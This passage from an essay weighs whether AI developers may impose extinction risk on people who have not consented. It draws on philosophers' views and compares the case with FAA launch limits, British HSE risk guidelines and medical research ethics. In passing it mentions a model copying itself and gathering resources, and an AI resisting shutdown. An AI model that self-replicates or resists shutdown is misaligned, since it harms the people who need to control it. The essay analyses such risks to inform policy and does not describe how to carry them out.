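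Physicists at the Manhattan Project faced a similar choice before the first nuclear test in 1945, when they worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but a report on the problem still said further work was highly desirable. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed".

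Despite the taxi example, Häggström doubts that the medical idea of informed consent can be extended to large engineering projects, because giving everyone a veto would stop technological progress. He also cites Hansson's view that an arrangement without a right to opt out shouldn't be called informed consent. He instead proposes collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition held. AI was prominent but rarely decisive in the 2026 midterms, which came only a little closer to meeting them.

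Democratic consent avoids giving each person a veto, but a majority could accept a 5 percent chance of extinction that a minority finds intolerable. That would still be better than a company making the decision, because the minority would have had a vote and a chance to persuade others.

### The Faust parameter

Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. He notes that even crossing a street has a minuscule chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is harder to judge. It means 8,000 deaths on average, but he is wary of relying on calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

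In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction from continued AI development that they would accept before wanting to halt it. He put his own at 2 percent. Häggström won't name a number, but says his is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

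He also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If 2 percent is acceptable for GPT-5, it seems acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. If each release carries a separate 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 55 percent for 30 releases. After 35, extinction is more likely than survival. To keep the total risk over 30 releases to 2 percent, each could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,500.

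The calculation assumes that each release carries an independent risk. Suppose instead that there is a 2 percent chance that developers' safety methods have a fatal flaw, and that the first release would reveal it. If humanity survived that release, the next 29 would add no risk, and the total would stay at 2 percent. The total risk is probably somewhere between these two estimates, because a more powerful model can expose a flaw that didn't matter in a weaker one.

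The record so far counts against the highest risk estimates for individual releases. If each of 30 past releases had carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of getting through all of them would have been about 4 percent. But the same record would be unsurprising if each release had carried a 2 percent risk, and it gives little reassurance about much more capable models. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, predicts in *Principles for the AGI Race* that companies will keep "rolling the dice" on whether their latest system has become dangerous.

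Nozick noticed that many acts together can be frightening even when the chance of harm from each is too small to frighten anyone. Banning them all would be excessive, so somebody has to decide which are valuable enough to allow. An AI company can't make that decision alone because it doesn't control how many models its rivals release.

### What the world might gain

Developers can fairly say that caution also leads to deaths. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in about 6 million more deaths.

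Whether that justifies the danger depends largely on how large the danger is. A 2 percent chance of extinction means 164 million deaths on average, the same number that a 27-year delay would cause. A 0.01 percent chance means 820,000 deaths, the same number that a seven-week delay would cause. So someone who accepts the 2 percent estimate should be willing to wait a long time for safer systems, while someone who accepts the 0.01 percent estimate should want little delay.

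This calculation adds up gains and losses across people, and Hansson doesn't think that is enough. On Thomson's view, people have a claim not to be killed but no claim to be saved, so a patient who dies without a cure because of a delay would have a weaker complaint than someone an AI system kills. Contractualists may disagree, since the patient still has a strong personal reason to object to the delay.

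Aaronson defended his 2 percent differently, arguing that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Suppose those other threats have a 5 percent chance of causing extinction this century, and advanced AI would cut this to 1 percent while adding a 2 percent risk of its own. The total risk would fall from 5 percent to about 3. The people who bear the risk from AI would also get the benefit, a lower overall chance of extinction, so even the farmer would be safer. If the numbers were right, the project might well satisfy Hansson's rule.

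But the numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out the option of building the same technology later. If other threats carry a risk of 5 percent a century, a ten-year delay exposes humanity to about half a percentage point of that risk. Waiting would be safer if ten years of safety research cut the danger from AI from 2 percent to 1 percent, but not if it cut the danger only to 1.8 percent. Other threats are therefore a much better reason to build advanced AI eventually than to build it as fast as possible.

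Saunders would set a high standard for claims like these. He thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom was probably too high even for the 1945 nuclear test. For AI, he suggests that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms to leave room for error, and that independent people should check the case. In the example, AI removes four percentage points of risk and adds two, so the benefit is only twice the harm. He would prefer proof that a system is safe regardless of its benefits, but he doubts anyone understands AI well enough to provide it.

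Developers also reply that someone else will build the technology anyway. Häggström observes that OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI then grew out of distrust of OpenAI. He accepts that this helps explain the race but argues that it does not excuse it.

### What investors' consent adds

On Nozick's view, nobody owes investors compensation if their shares fall, because they consented to the financial risk. Their investment also gives the company money that it could use to compensate the public, but Anthropic raised its money to pay for computing power.

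For Thomson, the question is whether the company has a good enough reason to endanger people. Investors' willingness to invest is some evidence that AI will be useful, since a company can't make lasting profits from products that nobody wants. But their accepting the chance of losing their own money is not a reason to endanger anyone else.

Under Hansson's rule, investors may make the exchange less fair, because they receive the profits while everyone shares the danger. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) later suggested sorting people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looking for troubling combinations. Anthropic's founders do all three. An ordinary shareholder bears the risk and benefits from it, but decides very little. The Kenyan farmer may only bear the risk, and other people buying shares doesn't change that.

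A contractualist can say that choosing to invest weakens investors' complaint if they lose money, since they had a good opportunity to avoid the loss. But each person's objection is considered separately, so a neighbour who never bought shares can object to the physical danger just as strongly. Saunders would go further and treat investors' approval with suspicion. He argues that people with vast amounts of money at stake should never make such decisions alone. In the elections that Häggström wants, an investor would have one vote, however many shares they owned.

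## How safety rules treat volunteers and bystanders

Governments already regulate activities that endanger both people who agreed to take part and people nearby. A rocket, for instance, can kill its passengers or crash into a town. Regulators have had to decide how much danger each group may face, so their rules show what difference consent makes in practice.

### Commercial spaceflight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private rocket launches in the United States, but Congress has barred it until 1 January 2028 from regulating the safety of the people on board. Passengers give informed consent instead. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, the operator must tell them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, describe the risks, give the vehicle's safety record and let them ask questions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) then requires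 each passenger to sign a form that names the vehicle and states that they are on board voluntarily.

The FAA sets numerical limits to protect people on the ground, who sign nothing. The eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the current text of the regulations, allows a launch only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than 0.0001. That is an average of at most one person killed or seriously injured per 10,000 identical launches. The chance that a launch harms any particular member of the public must also be no more than 1 in a million.

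The limit on total casualties allows each person less risk as a launch endangers more people. If a launch endangers 100 people equally, each can face at most a 1 in a million chance of harm, but for a town of 10,000 the maximum falls to 1 in 100 million each.

Passengers have no such limit. NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights, along with everyone on board. A passenger who accepted the same odds today would face about 15,000 times the risk that the FAA allows for someone on the ground. People who do essential work at a launch site but are not involved in the launch can each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm, ten times the public limit.

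Under launch safety rules, a SpaceX shareholder who lives near the launch site is a member of the public. Passengers accept the danger by boarding the rocket, but a shareholder may live on another continent. SpaceX therefore couldn't get permission to fly a riskier rocket by selling shares to everyone in the nearby town.

A limit on the risk of each launch doesn't limit the total risk. Elon Musk wants SpaceX's Starship to fly as many as 10,000 times a year by 2030. If each of those flights carried the maximum allowed risk, Starship would cause one casualty a year on average. Häggström raised the same problem with applying a risk limit to one AI model at a time.

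The FAA used to allow at most 6,412 aircraft a year to fly through the outer parts of the zones where rocket debris might fall. This limit gave it 95 percent confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. The FAA removed the cap on 8 June 2026 (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*), four days before SpaceX's shares began trading. Nobody asked airline passengers whether they accepted the change, though the FAA still keeps aircraft out of the most dangerous areas.

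The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* urges the FAA to consider raising the limits for people on the ground, arguing that strict limits hold back a valuable industry. The committee also discussed an annual risk budget for the whole industry but couldn't agree on one. The FAA's latest proposals, described in Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), would not change the limit on total casualties. A broader overhaul is due in 2027.

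### Industrial safety in Britain

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), limits the risk to volunteers as well as bystanders. The table shows the guidelines in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE said in 2025 that it didn't intend to change the framework's principles.

| One person's chance of death per year | Workers | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
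| **Unacceptable** | More than 1 in 1,000 | More than 1 in 10,000 |
| **Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable** | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 |
| **Broadly acceptable** | Less than 1 in a million | Less than 1 in a million |

In the middle range, a company must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Above the upper limit, an activity's benefits normally can't justify its risk. HSE bases such limits on the premise that everyone has "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection", which resembles the right against risk that Hansson starts from.

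Safety rules therefore set a higher risk limit for workers who agree to a job, but they don't remove the limit. A steeplejack might accept a 1 in 100 chance of death each year for triple pay, but his employer couldn't use his agreement to show that the risk was tolerable. HSE allows exceptions only for "fairly exceptional groups".

These limits rarely matter in practice, because most industries are much safer than they require. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work. HSE also describes the limits as guidelines to apply with common sense.

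Under HSE's separate guideline for disasters, an accident that could kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. The figure comes from a study of oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk, and ministers judged that it would be just tolerable after improvements. Ministers, rather than the plants' owners and investors, made that decision for the residents, who didn't each consent.

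### Medical research

Medical ethics rules cover bystanders much less fully than participants. A US ethics committee must weigh the risks to "human subjects", meaning people researchers treat, interact with or collect private information about. A participant's partner who catches an infection during a trial may not meet that definition.

The problem became urgent in 2016, when researchers wanted to infect volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. Zika is usually mild in adults, but it can spread through sex and severely damage a fetus. An ethics panel that the US National Institutes of Health helped convene concluded in 2017 that such a trial was not yet justified, partly because of the danger to people who hadn't volunteered. Volunteers had been willing all along, but researchers at Johns Hopkins University were able to run a Zika trial later only once they took precautions,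 which included keeping volunteers in an inpatient unit after infection.

Volunteers sometimes agree to limits on their own freedom to protect bystanders. A patient who receives a pig's kidney, for example, might catch an animal virus and pass it on. US guidelines from 2001 therefore call for recipients to accept lifelong monitoring, never donate blood and tell close contacts about the danger. An investor who buys shares takes on no comparable duties.

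Rules for genetic research also give bystanders some representation. National Institutes of Health guidelines require a committee that reviews the biological safety of such research to include at least two members from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. These members can't consent on the community's behalf, but they can raise objections that volunteers and researchers might overlook.

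### Starr's factor of 1,000

The tenfold difference between Britain's limits for workers and the public is small compared with the best-known estimate of how people treat voluntary and involuntary risks. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones that bring similar benefits.

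Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity. He measured the benefit of a voluntary activity by how much the average participant spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one by his estimate of how much it added to a person's income. He then plotted risks against benefits and compared the two groups.

The method assumes that people accept the risks they live with, because society has found an acceptable balance through trial and error. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies. The respondents thought many of the existing risks were too high. People may live with a risk, such as dirty air, because they have no way to avoid it.

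The factor of 1,000 is also fragile. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on his assumptions and how he handled the data. Slovic and colleagues later argued that much of the apparent dislike of involuntary risks might come from other features these risks often share, such as the potential to kill many people at once.

Measuring risk by the hour also matters, because exposure times differ. If a sport is 1,000 times as dangerous per hour as living near a power plant, someone who plays it for nine hours a year faces about the same yearly risk as a resident who is near the plant all the time.

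Fischhoff and colleagues still found that people tolerate more risk from voluntary activities, so Starr was probably right about the direction of the effect. But his factor describes how much risk people put up with, and a company can't use it to work out how much risk is acceptable to impose on them.

### Applying the limits to AI

Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, which means a risk of death of at least 1 percent a year for each person. That is about 100 times Britain's limit for the public and ten times its limit for workers. Guidelines from Britain's Health and Safety Executive would class this risk as unacceptable even if everyone on Earth had agreed to it as workers do.

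Consent can make more difference when the estimated risk is lower. A 3 percent chance of extinction this century is about 1 in 2,500 a year, which is four times the public limit but below the worker limit. That risk could be tolerable for volunteers, if developers had taken all reasonable precautions, but unacceptable for everyone else.

The FAA's limit on total casualties is far stricter. With 8.2 billion people at risk, the chance of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 82 trillion to keep expected deaths below 0.0001. Even crossing the street might exceed that limit if Häggström is right that it has a minuscule chance of starting a global catastrophe.

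The results differ so much because the British limit applies to each person's risk, while the American one applies to the total risk across everybody. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction would just meet Britain's limit for the public, but it would mean 820,000 deaths a year on average. Near a factory, few enough people are at risk that the two approaches give more similar results.

Britain's guideline for disasters confirms that American strictness is not the main reason for the difference. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, assumed for chemical plants that the permitted chance of an accident falls in proportion to the number of deaths. On that assumption, extending the guideline from 50 deaths to 8.2 billion gives a limit of about 1 in 820 billion a year. But HSE warns that the guideline might not suit even a burst dam, so it is a very poor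 guide to extinction.

None of these limits was designed for personal judgements about an unprecedented global event. The eCFR text requires launch companies to use accurate data and statistically valid methods, and to check their results against past accidents and tests. Estimates of extinction risk from AI cannot be checked against past cases, because there are none. HSE allows expert advice where evidence is lacking, but experts on AI disagree far more than its limits allow for.

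Nobody could credibly show that a risk was as low as 1 in 82 trillion. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when an argument produces a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter much more than the probability itself. Suppose a safety argument puts a risk at 1 in 82 trillion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake. If the true risk in that case is 1 in a million, the overall risk is about 1 in a billion, or 82,000 times the limit.

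This uncertainty does not justify letting a developer go ahead. The FAA would not license a rocket launch if the company said it could not estimate how many people the launch might kill.

Another part of the FAA's rules may suit AI better because it doesn't always require an estimate of how likely a failure is. To protect the public from accidents with many casualties, a launch company can choose one of three approaches:

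- **Stopping the flight.** The company can destroy or shut down a rocket that goes off course before it endangers a town.
- **Limiting the damage.** The company can show that even if a foreseeable failure happened, it would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average.
- **Proving reliability.** The company can show that the vehicle has a good enough record.

A frontier AI developer could try to build a shutdown system that works even if an AI resists it, show that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or rely on its models' safety record. A good record would be the least reassuring of the three for a much more capable model.

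### What AI developers treat as acceptable

Developers mostly rely on something like the second approach. They set capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches them. In May 2024, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and 13 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the point at which severe risks, unless reduced, would be "intolerable". The companies choose the thresholds themselves, although they agreed to consider outside views.

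The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Before OpenAI releases a model with a "High" capability in a dangerous area, the model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. OpenAI doesn't specify how low the probability must be, and its own leaders make the final decision. It also says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, whereas Britain's Health and Safety Executive doesn't let a chemical plant become more dangerous because a competitor's plant already is.

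Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung defend capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) as a practical necessity, since estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They still recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and choose the thresholds accordingly. Otherwise, a company can say which capabilities would worry it without saying how many lives it is prepared to risk. They think regulators should ultimately set the limit. This seems right, because a developer that sets its own limit, as the European Union's code of practice allows, profits from loosening it.

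International standards don't yet fill the gap. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most AI standards predate general-purpose systems, and that some of developers' new safety practices may undermine established ones. They note that the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A company that used only this definition could treat deaths as a threat to its business, much as a prospectus does. For AI safety, Ziosi and colleagues give priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

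Neither OpenAI's framework nor the European code sets a stricter limit for people who haven't agreed to the danger. OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts a death the same whether the victim was a paying customer or a farmer who had never used AI. A single limit would be reasonable if it were strict enough for the farmer, but nobody can check whether it is because it isn't stated as a number. A separate limit for volunteers might cover employees who agree to test a dangerous system in a sealed laboratory. Investors would remain under the public limit, like SpaceX shareholders who live near a launch site.
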